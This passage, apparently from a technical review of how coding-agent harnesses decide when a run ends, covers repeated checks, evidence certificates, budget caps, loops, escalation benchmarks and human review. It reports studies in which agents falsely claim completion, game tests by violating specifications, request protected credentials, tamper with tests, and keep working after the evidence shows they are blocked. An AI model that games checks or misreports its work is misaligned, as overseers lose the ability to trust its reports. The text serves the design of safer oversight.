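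Larger tasks could have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so agents newer than those tested, which ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, may do better.

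Adding visible tests did not reliably help. When the researchers included tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent can do the work but lacks a signal to guide it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

Even a large, well-established test suite leaves some behavior untested. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed the full suite and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the failures involved invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that accepts two. A compiler should reject these, but the suite had checked only that valid programs worked.

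### Checking again until the work passes

A harness that sends rejected work back to the agent also gives wrong work another chance to pass. Suppose the work stays wrong, and the check mistakenly passes it with probability *a* on each try. The check then rejects it with probability 1 − *a*. If the tries are independent, it rejects all *n* of them with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*, so the probability that wrong work passes at least once is:

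1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

If a check has a false-pass rate of 5%, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 independent faulty attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A check that seems reliable when used once can therefore be unreliable as a stop rule, because the harness stops at the first pass and ignores the earlier rejections.

| False-pass rate per try | Within 5 tries | Within 20 tries | Within 50 tries |
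|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the total risk below 5% over 20 tries, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.26% per try.

In practice, some of the agent's tries may be correct, which lowers the risk. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of being correct, and correct work always passes. With a false-pass rate of 5%, about 5% of runs would then end in a false completion. If each try has only a 10% chance of being correct, 31% of runs would, so the same check is much less trustworthy on tasks the agent can rarely do.

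The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is often not true. A script that tests unchanged files will normally return the same result each time, so repeating it adds no new chance of an error. A check may also always miss one kind of fault. If that fault is present in 5% of tasks, the risk stays at 5% after 20 tries instead of rising to 64%. In general, when some tasks are more likely than others to pass wrongly, the average risk after repeated tries is lower than the formula gives for the average false-pass rate.

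Models do repeat their errors. Wang and colleagues took cases in which a model had wrongly reported COMPLETED and asked the same question again. The answer was again COMPLETED in all 820 follow-ups. Asking the same model for several votes would have given false reassurance in these cases. Evaluators can also repeatedly reject a correct report. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a post for the investment firm a16z, Li (2026) describes giving an agent a deliberately unreachable goal. The agent correctly reported that the goal was impossible, but the evaluator sent it back 14 times.

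Independence also fails when the agent learns from each rejection what the check tests for, which can raise the risk above the formula's estimate. If the false-pass rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per try, wrong work has a 96% chance of passing within 20 tries. An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix found a similar pattern. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, guided by a test of each program in isolation. The share of tasks where the program ran faster in that test but not in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

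One precaution is to hold back a separate check and run it once, after the repeated check has passed. If its errors are independent of the repeated check's and it also passes 5% of wrong work, the 64% risk falls to about 3%. The agent must not receive the result and try again, because the held-out check would then become another visible one. If the work fails the held-out check, the run should end as unfinished or go to a person.

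### Requiring evidence before a run can stop

In their scripted comparison of stop rules, Wang and colleagues also tested a harness that read the state of the task directly. With this harness, 81.1% of runs completed the task, compared with 53.8% when a message without a tool call ended the run. The harness's completion rate fell to 40.8% when the prompt telling the agent to continue did not authorise it to use default values, because many agents stopped to ask for details.

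For tasks that end in an answer, Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination. The agent may stop with a "complete" status only if it submits a certificate that links every required part of its answer to results in the record of the run. Ordinary code then checks the certificate. Suppose the online shop asks an agent for the total refunds it paid in March:

1. Before the run, the developer writes a contract that requires one figure, the total refunds for March, calculated as a sum. The agent can't change the contract.
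2. During the run, a trusted program called an adapter keeps a receipt for each tool call, showing whether it succeeded, what it returned and which dates it covered.
3. To stop, the agent submits the total, the receipts it used and the calculation.
4. The verifier confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and record, that no required figure is missing, and that the receipts exist, succeeded and cover March.
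5. It repeats the permitted calculation. If the result matches, the run can stop. If any check fails, the verifier returns "continue" with a reason.

A confident closing message does not affect this process. The verifier should detect whether the agent has invented a receipt, used figures from April or changed the total after retrieving the data.

Liu tested the method by introducing eight kinds of fault into each of 36 artificial data tasks. The verifier approved all 36 correct cases and none of the 288 faulty ones. An existing rule-based critic approved 252 of the faulty cases, but it was a weak comparison because it missed seven of the eight faults on every task. A rule that trusts the agent's completion signal approved the same number. A language model that read the whole record was a stronger comparison, approving 56 of the faulty cases but only half of the correct ones.

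In a second experiment, agents continued working after a rejection. When they started from incomplete work, none of 66 runs under Liu's method stopped too early without support, compared with 40 of 66 under a fuller version of the critic that could attempt recovery. When runs that started from complete work are included, 97 of 132 runs under Liu's method ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 under the critic. Liu's method used about 0.9 more decision turns per run and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. Its other 35 runs did not reach a supported answer, so a pipeline still needs another way to end such runs.

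The method stopped no runs too early in the first experiment, which is less surprising given that Liu designed the faults to match the conditions that the verifier checks. The second experiment included three new kinds of fault, and the method again stopped no runs too early, though the sample was only 18 runs. All the tasks were artificial, a single language model did the work, and no independent group has reported reproducing the results.

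The method also depends on the contract and the adapter. If the adapter records a false value, the verifier will accept a certificate based on it. If the contract omits a requirement, the verifier won't check for it. Liu's contracts specify which answers the agent must give and how it may calculate them, but as described, they include no minimum acceptable value. On the slow telephone line, a certificate that correctly reported the measured speed could therefore pass unless the developer added a comparison with the required speed.

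## Limits: what ends a run that does not end itself

Some runs never meet their completion condition, such as the 35 in Liu's second experiment that never reached a supported answer. If nothing else stops such a run, it can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. A limit is a cap on turns, time, tokens or money that ends a run whether or not the work is done. Unlike a completion condition, a limit checks only how much the run has used, so reaching it doesn't show how good the work is.

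*Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each coding task, capped each attempt at 50 turns and $2. The turn cap ended 17% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 37% by GPT-5.2 and 48% by Kimi K2.5. At the cap, the harness submitted whatever code the agent had written. Of 94 such submissions from GPT-5.2, 33 solved the task, as did 24 of 48 from Claude Opus 4.6. A harness that discarded unfinished work would have recorded those 57 solutions as failures.

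Raising a limit doesn't necessarily help the runs that reach it. In *Codoku* (2026), a benchmark of program-reasoning puzzles, 784 unsuccessful runs ended at a limit while the agent was still working. When the researchers doubled the time, cost and request budgets for GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved only eight more of 54 cases.

When a run hits a limit, the harness should record which limit it was and keep the latest files and test results so that a person can judge the work. Codex records the limit with its "budget-limited" status.

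### Turns, time, tokens and money

| Cap on | What it controls | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The number of model calls | Many tool calls within one turn, and turns that cost more as the conversation grows |
| Time | How long the user waits | Heavy spending within a short period |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model processes | Large price differences between new and stored text |
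| Money | The bill for model calls | Effects outside the bill, such as emails sent to customers |

A turn cap is the easiest limit to apply, but it doesn't limit the number of tool calls if the model can write a program that calls tools in a loop. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) therefore also caps tool calls within each turn. With its limit of 40 turns and its looser cap of 80 calls per turn, an agent could still make 3,200 calls. If the tool sends emails, the per-turn cap matters more than the turn cap.

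Agents may also plan better under a turn limit than under a time limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents running GPT-5.1 reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when they had between five and nine turns, but did poorly when they had a time limit instead. The researchers warn that the two conditions differed in other ways, and negotiation is very different from repairing code.

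Many harnesses combine caps. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming competition between models, allowed 30 turns and $1 per editing round and told the agent after each step how much of each it had used. Agents almost never reached the money cap, but some models often ran out of turns. The money cap in *Scrouting* stopped only five attempts. In both cases, the money cap mainly protected against unusual runs, such as one that loads whole files into the conversation.

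Claude Code has options to cap the number of turns and the dollars spent, but an unofficial copy of Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists both as available only in non-interactive mode. A developer who sets a goal in an interactive session and leaves for the night therefore can't rely on either.

### Loops that only the model can end

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a path that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agent steps with no effective cap. "Infinite" here means that nothing guarantees an end, though most runs through such a loop may still finish normally.

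Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project, in code that connects an agent to models from the company Moonshot:

1. The code sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the "finish reason" in the reply, a field that shows why the model stopped writing.
3. If the model has requested a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the finish reason is still "tool_calls", the code returns to step 1 with the longer conversation.

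The loop ends only when the model returns a reply with another finish reason. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the code has an exit and a "break" command, but that command only leaves the inner loop that goes through the tool requests. If the model asks for a tool other than web search, the code leaves the inner loop, adds nothing to the conversation and sends it again. The code has no cap on calls or time to stop this from repeating.

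A cap also has to cover the whole loop, including restarts. Suppose the online shop caps its agent at 20 turns, and an outer program restarts the agent whenever an evaluator rejects the repair. After ten starts, the agent may have used 200 turns without exceeding its cap. The shop also needs a cap on restarts or total turns. Claude Code's cap on consecutive Stop-hook blocks has a similar gap, since any tool call resets the count.

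To find such loops, Hou and colleagues built a static analyser, which examines code without running it. It maps which parts of an agent program can trigger which others, then looks for cycles that make model calls or lengthen the conversation without an effective cap. They applied it to 6,549 public Python repositories built on eight agent frameworks. The analyser found 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 reduced to 74. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects.

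The most common kinds were retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14), all without a cap. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and tries again, with no limit on attempts.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, which is low partly because the analyser accepts the frameworks' default caps. It also misses some loops; the researchers found seven more by checking alerts from two other methods. When they repeated the GPT-5.5 step twice, it kept only 64 of the 68 confirmed cases the first time and 60 the second.

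A scan of this kind can't show how often a loop has run out of control, or detect an agent that makes no progress within its cap, for example by changing the same line back and forth for 500 turns or retrying a login without the password it needs. Hou and colleagues exclude such behaviour because the code alone doesn't reveal it.

### How cost grows with the number of turns

A long run costs more than its number of turns suggests, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again on every turn. If each turn adds 4,000 tokens, the model reads 4,000 tokens on the first turn, 8,000 on the second and 200,000 on the fiftieth. The total over *n* turns is:

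4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 2,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1)

Doubling the run from 50 to 100 turns therefore almost quadruples the input. The table uses the November 2026 rates for Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 5.1 million | 20.2 million |
| Input cost without caching | $20.40 | $80.80 |
| Input cost with caching | $1.98 | $5.96 |

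The second row uses the standard rate of $4 per million input tokens. With caching, the provider stores the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less to read it again. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reread it. Over 50 turns, storing 200,000 new tokens costs $1.00 and rereading 4.9 million costs $0.98. Output costs extra, at $20 per million tokens.

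These savings last only while the text stays cached. If a slow test or an absent user delays turn 50 until the cache has expired, that turn's input costs $1.00 instead of about $0.06. A token cap alone therefore gives little control over spending, and a user who wants to dispute a bill needs separate counts for cached and uncached tokens.

*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs with simulated caching. Assuming near-ideal caching, the cache supplied 98.6% of input tokens, and ignoring it overstated the cost about sevenfold on average. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with 4% for the average size of tool results. Some of this association follows from how cost is calculated, and the paper did not test whether agents could use fewer turns and still succeed.

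The 4,000 tokens in the example are also on the high side. In one set of runs described below, the conversation reached about 43,000 tokens after about 50 turns, or roughly 800 per turn. At that rate, every cost in the table would be a fifth as large.

### Work that continues after the task is solved

An agent can also waste turns after it has succeeded. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured this on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software issues. They saved the agent's code changes after every step, which corresponds to a turn here. After the run, they put each distinct version through the benchmark's tests, which the agent never saw.

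If the first correct version appears at step *F* and the run ends at step *S*, the termination lag is *S* − *F*. Dividing the lag by *S* gives the share of the run that came after the first correct version. The table shows medians for runs that ended with a correct version. The last column covers all runs that reached a correct version and gives the share in which the agent later broke it and never repaired it.

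| Model | Benchmark | Lag in steps | Share of the run | Correct fix lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 6 | 36% | 4% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median lag of 10 steps, or 54% of the run. These late turns also cost the most. In the cost example, the last 18 of 50 turns (36%) account for 59% of the input tokens and, with caching, about 48% of the input cost.

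Some of this work is useful. Agents spent 48–63% of the steps after the first correct version running tests, writing checks or building the project. An agent that can't see the benchmark's tests needs some of this evidence to know that it has finished. The lag is therefore the most that perfect stopping could save, and any practical rule is likely to save less. Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

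### Stopping when the same code passes twice

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that needs no hidden information. The harness ends the run when the agent's own tests have passed twice with no code changes in between. The researchers replayed recorded runs to calculate what the agent would have submitted under this rule, and at what cost.

They compared it with two other ways of stopping, one of which was to ask the agent, after its first passing test, whether it wanted to submit. The agent chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, so asking changed the cost by less than 1%. In 61–72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its code already passed the hidden tests.

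The other method was to ask a fresh judge, which was the same model given only the issue, the current code and the passing test. The table compares the methods for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, in two harnesses. The last column shows the difference, in percentage points, from letting every run finish.

| Harness | What ends the run | Cost saved | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Two passes on the same code | 20.8% | −0.5 |
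| mini-SWE-agent | Approval from a fresh judge | 14.0% | −0.5 |
| SWE-agent | First pass | 59.9% | −5.4 |
| SWE-agent | Two passes on the same code | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| SWE-agent | Approval from a fresh judge | 32.5% | −2.3 |

The judge saved less mainly because it was too strict. In mini-SWE-agent, it voted to continue on 160 of 272 versions that already passed the hidden tests.

The mini-SWE-agent rows use an early scoring method that missed some of the agents' edits. With corrected scoring, the two-pass rule saved 22.8% in 386 further runs, and the share of tasks solved fell by 1.0 percentage point. The researchers had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss, and their data could not rule out a larger one. The evidence for the saving is therefore strong, but it doesn't establish that the rule loses almost no successes.

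Yang and colleagues break the loss into three factors:

loss = *r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed the code later, and *δ* is the share of these changes that would have repaired failing code, minus the share that would have broken working code. For the two-pass rule in SWE-agent, *r* was 88%, *u* was 40% and *δ* was 8%. Their product is the loss of 2.8 points.

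A team can measure *r* and *u* from its own records, but needs separate tests to measure *δ*, which can be negative. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so the rule raised the number of solved tasks by 0.9 points while saving 13.5%.

Two passes are still weak evidence of completion. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the harness detected a passing test. Most of those runs would have failed even if they had continued, so stopping early prevented few successes, but a pipeline that labels them "complete" would record false completions. The study covered only open models, and the results may differ for the strongest commercial ones.

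Turn caps saved money less effectively than the two-pass rule. A cap set at the length that three-quarters of the agent's runs stayed within cut costs by 13–21%. The share of tasks solved fell by 8–16 points when the harness discarded unfinished work, and by up to 4.3 points when it submitted the current code. Under the same early scoring, the two-pass rule saved 18–23% and stayed within 3 points of full runs.

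The two-pass rule can't replace a cap, because it does nothing when tests never pass. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the rule stopped only 3% of runs, while half of all runs reached the step limit.

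## Escalation: when an agent should hand the problem to a person

A turn cap will end a run whose tests never pass, but it doesn't fix the cause. If a login test needs a password the agent doesn't have, another 50 turns won't help, but the developer could supply it in a minute if the agent escalated the problem.

An agent can hand a problem to a person too early or too late. In a premature handoff, the agent gives up before trying the reasonable remedies available, and a person spends time on a fault that a retry would have fixed. In over-persistence, the agent continues after its own evidence shows that it can't make progress without outside help.

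### Weighing the two errors

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for a single decision. Let *p* be the agent's probability of being right, *w* the cost of a wrong action and *h* the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average and escalating costs *h*, so escalating is cheaper when:

*p* < 1 − *h*/*w*

If a developer's time costs $20 and a faulty repair costs $80, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right, *p*, is below 75%. When the password is missing, *p* is close to zero, so the agent should escalate as long as an error costs more than the developer's time. After a network error that usually clears, *p* is high and the agent should retry.

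Models don't apply such a rule consistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold, so a firm that switches models may change how often its pipeline escalates, even if it changes no settings.

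Agents also miss gaps in their instructions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On software tasks, the four models asked about only 24–36% of the gaps, and 26–57% of their questions were about a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of these tasks within three attempts when it had all the details, but 9.4% when it had to ask for them. The drop is this large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve without the missing details.

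### The obstacle determines the right response

| Obstacle | Example in the login run | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | The agent has no permission to change the login code | Check the permitted remedies, then ask a person for access |
| Temporary | The connection to the test machine fails twice | Retry, then carry on |
| Blocks only testing | The agent can edit the login code but can't open the tests | Save the repair and state that it is untested |
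| Misdescribed task | The login already works | Check the reported fault, report the mismatch and leave the code alone |

An agent should escalate permanent errors but not temporary ones, and the first error message often doesn't show which kind it has hit. As *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out, an agent may discover the reason to hold back only by using its tools, and if it has already taken an irreversible action by then, a correction in words can't repair the damage.

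Misdescribed tasks are common in software maintenance, where a bug report can stay open after the bug is fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents changed working code in 35–65% of cases.

A prompt that reduces unnecessary edits can also make an agent leave more faulty code unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases when it received only the report, and in 47.5% when the prompt also told it to reproduce the bug first. When the prompt added that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix, it did so correctly in 88.5% of cases. But on 150 tasks where an earlier repair had failed, the same prompt raised the share of runs that wrongly left the code unchanged from 77.3% to 93.6%.

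### How ImpasseBench marks the point of sufficient evidence

A researcher can't say that an agent stopped too late without knowing when it had learned enough to stop. *Knowing When to Stop: The Evidence-Action Gap in Coding Agents* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark built around that moment. It takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and injects one of twelve kinds of blocker into each run. Six kinds are permanent, three block only testing, two are temporary, and in the last the reported bug is already absent.

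Eight models attempted every applicable combination and the unblocked tasks, once with basic tools and once with an added escalation tool, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps (turns) each. The cap rarely cut normal work short, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one ended within it.

Code, not a model, marks the step at which the evidence suffices. In one blocker, the administrator account owns the source folder, so the agent can read the code but not change it:

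1. The agent tries to edit a file, and the system denies permission.
2. The agent lists the folder and sees that the administrator owns it, or tries to change the permissions and meets a refusal.

After both observations, the agent has enough evidence that it needs someone with higher privileges. If the blocker is instead a missing software package, the agent must also have tried to install it. If the blocker is a lost connection to the test environment, the agent must have seen three failures in a row, because the temporary version of this fault returns the same error twice and then clears.

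Chen and colleagues describe these thresholds as rules for the experiment, not as general limits on useful retries. A stricter rule would move the marked step a little later, but many agents went on for so long that this would hardly change the result. In one run with the read-only folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair sqlparse, a library for processing database queries. According to the detailed case record, it had sufficient evidence at step 13 and made 67 more tool calls before the cap ended the run, though in the paper's opening figure the evidence comes at step 5. With the escalation tool, the same model had the evidence at step 12 and made 30 more calls before it asked for write access at step 43.

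### What agents did once they had the evidence

The table covers the six permanent blockers. The first row includes all 4,344 pairs of runs, and the other rows include only the 4,271 pairs in which both runs reached sufficient evidence.

| | Basic tools | With escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average step at which they reached it | 7.5 | 7.5 |
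| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents almost always found the evidence, and found it early, but many didn't act on it. The escalation tool didn't change the diagnosis, but it shortened what came after it.

A request is unsafe if it seeks protected credentials or tries to tamper with the project's tests, even if the system refuses it. With permanent blockers, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence, so a pipeline that stops promptly at that point would avoid most of them. Shorter runs leave fewer opportunities for unsafe requests, so the fall from 3.89% to 0.68% doesn't show that agents with the tool made safer choices at each step.

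The basic tools already let an agent end honestly by marking its work as unverified and explaining why, so the improvement came from more than having an honest way to stop. The researchers added the tool together with an instruction to use it for lasting problems that the agent couldn't resolve, and they didn't test the two separately. The instruction may account for much of the gain, because in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, an instruction alone had a large effect once it presented inaction as an acceptable result.

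An earlier experiment found a similar effect when the tests contradicted the written specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) let agents flag such a task for a person and end the run. With this option, GPT-5 passed the tests by violating the specification in 9% of tasks, down from 54%, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 12%, down from 49%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

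These results are a reason to give unattended agents a way to ask people questions. Claude Code has a setting that blocks the model's questions when nobody is present, so a developer using it would need to provide another channel, such as a ticket queue that somebody reads.

### Differences between models

The average effect in ImpasseBench combines models with very different habits. The table again covers the permanent blockers.

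| Model | Budget exhausted, basic tools | Budget exhausted, escalation tool | Change in calls after evidence | Runs ending in a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | −42.4 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | −45.0 | 82.0% |
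| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | −0.9 | 19.7% |

The tool helped most where agents had been hitting the cap. The Qwen models rarely hit it because they usually ended the run themselves and marked the work as unverified. A harness that checks only whether the model has called its completion tool would record those runs as finished. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 24 of the 29 runs that still contained an unsafe request after the evidence.

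The escalation tool also caused a few premature handoffs. In one temporary fault, the test environment rejected two calls and then recovered. In ten of the 816 runs with the tool, the agent handed over anyway (nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5). These ten runs left no code changes, so they all failed the hidden tests.

In each of these ten runs, the agent first met the fault while using the file editor. Terra escalated in nine of the 15 runs where the editor failed first, but in none of the 87 where a shell command failed first. Terra and Kimi continued after meeting the fault in the editor in 14 runs. All 14 produced a repair, and eight passed the tests. In ten of them, the agent switched to the command line and never used the editor again. A harness could therefore require the agent to try another permitted method before handing off to a person, without making it retry the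 tool that failed.

The tool also did little for agents that faced a misdescribed task. The benchmark required them to report the mismatch and leave the code unchanged, which happened in only 10.7% of runs without the tool and 11.5% with it. For blockers that prevented only testing, the share of correct endings rose by 8.5 percentage points, almost entirely because of one blocker, the loss of the test environment after an edit. When agents couldn't read the test files, correct endings rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Some of the remaining agents may have verified their repairs another way. The researchers determined whether agents had verified their work as claimed in fewer than 1% of cases, so the benchmark can't show how many claims were false.

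### A monitor for models that don't ask

Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which seldom used the escalation tool. The monitor is ordinary code that reads each tool call and its output. If it finds a denied edit, administrator ownership and a refused permission change for the same file, it adds a message before the next model call. The message lists the three observations and prompts the agent to review what work remains possible. It also includes a ticket, with the evidence and attempts already filled in, that the agent can submit if it decides to escalate.

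The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five permanent blockers, in 510 runs with the monitor and 510 without it. When the agent escalated, a script removed the blocker and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

| Blocker (102 runs each) | Escalations without and with monitor | Repairs solved without and with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source folder not writable | 4, then 79 | 2, then 43 |
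| Source files not readable | 12, then 51 | 4, then 26 |
| Read-only file system | 2, then 14 | 0, then 7 |
| Full disk | 3, then 14 | 1, then 9 |
| Test environment lost early | 62, then 59 | 32, then 26 |
| All five | 16.3%, then 42.5% | 7.6%, then 21.8% |

More than half of the gain came from the folder the agent couldn't write to. The monitor sent no reminders about a lost test environment, because both temporary and lasting faults can cause repeated connection errors. Results for that blocker didn't improve.

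No repair succeeded before the script removed the blocker, so every solved task depended on an escalation. About half of the escalations led to a correct repair, both without the monitor (39 of 83) and with it (111 of 217), so the monitor helped mainly by increasing the number of escalations. The model also solved about half of the unblocked tasks, which suggests that an agent can resume after help with little loss. In practice, a person may take hours to respond or may refuse.

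The monitor failed the researchers' test for harmlessness on unblocked tasks. To pass, the share of tasks solved had to be at least as high with the monitor as without it, with strong evidence against a loss of more than three percentage points. The share fell from 50.3% to 49.0%, and the data could not rule out a loss of more than ten points. No reminder appeared in these runs, so the monitor probably didn't cause the difference, but the experiment doesn't establish that it is harmless.

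### What a usable ticket contains

A ticket helps only if the recipient can act on it without rereading the whole run. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra evaluate 3,149 tickets from the main experiment, showing it only each ticket and its task. It rated 74.1% sufficient for a person to start work and the remaining 25.9% partly sufficient.

Almost every ticket fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% of tickets described the agent's progress only in part, omitting some of what it had changed, what it had tested or what remained to be done. Of the tickets that fell short overall, 97% had this gap. The form is a likely cause, because it had fields for the evidence, the attempted remedies and the requested action, but none for progress.

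Models that escalated often did not always write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 submitted tickets in 82.0% of its runs, but only 52.7% of those tickets were rated sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B submitted few tickets, and 86.9% were rated sufficient. Terra received the highest rating, 92.1%, but the judge was also Terra. The judge didn't know which model had written each ticket, but it may still have favoured its own style, and no person checked the ratings. The ratings also don't measure whether the information in a ticket is true, only whether the ticket contains enough of it.

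*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two items to those that Chen and colleagues rated: the original task in the user's exact words, and the saved state of the run, so the agent can resume without starting over. The following ticket for the login run combines the two lists.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Fix the failing login test" |
| Obstacle and evidence | The test needs the test account's password. In turn 5 it stopped with the message "password not set" |
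| Remedies tried | The agent read the setup guide and the test settings, and neither contains the password |
| Progress | The agent has edited the login code and saved the change. The other 11 tests pass, but the login test hasn't run since the edit |
| Request | Add the password to the test settings |
| Condition for resuming | The login test starts without the "password not set" message |
| Saved state | The location of the changed files and the stored conversation |

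The harness can fill in the task, the saved state and the list of changed files in an escalation request from its own records, which gives the model less opportunity to omit or misreport them. The request should be as narrow as possible and remain a suggestion. For example, an administrator may have made a source folder read-only on purpose, so it may be right to refuse a request for write access.

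### Whether training for completion causes over-persistence

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that over-persistence exists, varies between models, and can be reduced by changing the tools and instructions. They attribute it to training that rewards agents for finishing tasks, but the experiment doesn't test this, because they didn't train any model or compare versions of one model before and after such training.

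Differences between models also complicate the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never exhausted the budget, while Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted it in 90.4% of runs, although their developers probably trained all three to complete tasks. The researchers also use a bias towards completion to explain why the Qwen models ended their runs early instead of escalating. An explanation that covers both continuing too long and ending early is hard to disprove without a training experiment.

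Cim and colleagues also found late stopping in runs that had already solved the task, so it isn't limited to blocked tasks. Training agents to complete tasks could contribute, but so could their need to check their work.

Other experiments show that training can change when a model stops or asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalising irrelevant ones. It then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), rewarding a model for halting once it noticed missing information made it better at declining questions it couldn't answer.

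*AbstentionBench* (2025) provides the closest evidence that rewarding correct answers can do harm. In the Tülu family of models, a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the models worse at declining unanswerable questions. An earlier stage, in which the models imitated example answers, had also made them worse at declining questions that lacked necessary details, so rewards for correctness weren't the only cause. The models were answering questions, not working through long tasks with tools. Researchers could test whether the explanation holds for coding agents by running ImpasseBench on versions of one model saved before and after it was trained to complete tasks.

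## Human review: what counts as checking a decision

Escalation tickets and approval prompts put a decision in front of a person, but the person may not examine it. A developer who clicks "approve" without reading leaves the same record as one who checked carefully, so a firm that counts approvals can believe it has human review when it doesn't.

A person's answer counts as a review only if four conditions hold:

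1. The person sees the evidence that bears on the decision.
2. The person has time to examine it.
3. The person understands it well enough to recognise a mistake.
4. The person can still change the outcome.

The law on automated decisions applies a similar test to human involvement. The table applies the conditions to three points in the login repair.

| Condition | Approval prompt, clicked | Plan, read before work begins | Finished change, merged unread |
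|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One proposed command, without its result | The intended approach, without any results | Changed lines and test output, which nobody opened |
| Time | Often a few seconds, in the middle of other work | As long as the developer wants | Possibly enough, but nobody used it |
| Understanding | Hard if the command is long or out of context | Easier, because the plan states a purpose | None |
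| Power to change the outcome | Yes, for one action | Yes, for the whole approach | Yes until the merge, then only by reversing it |

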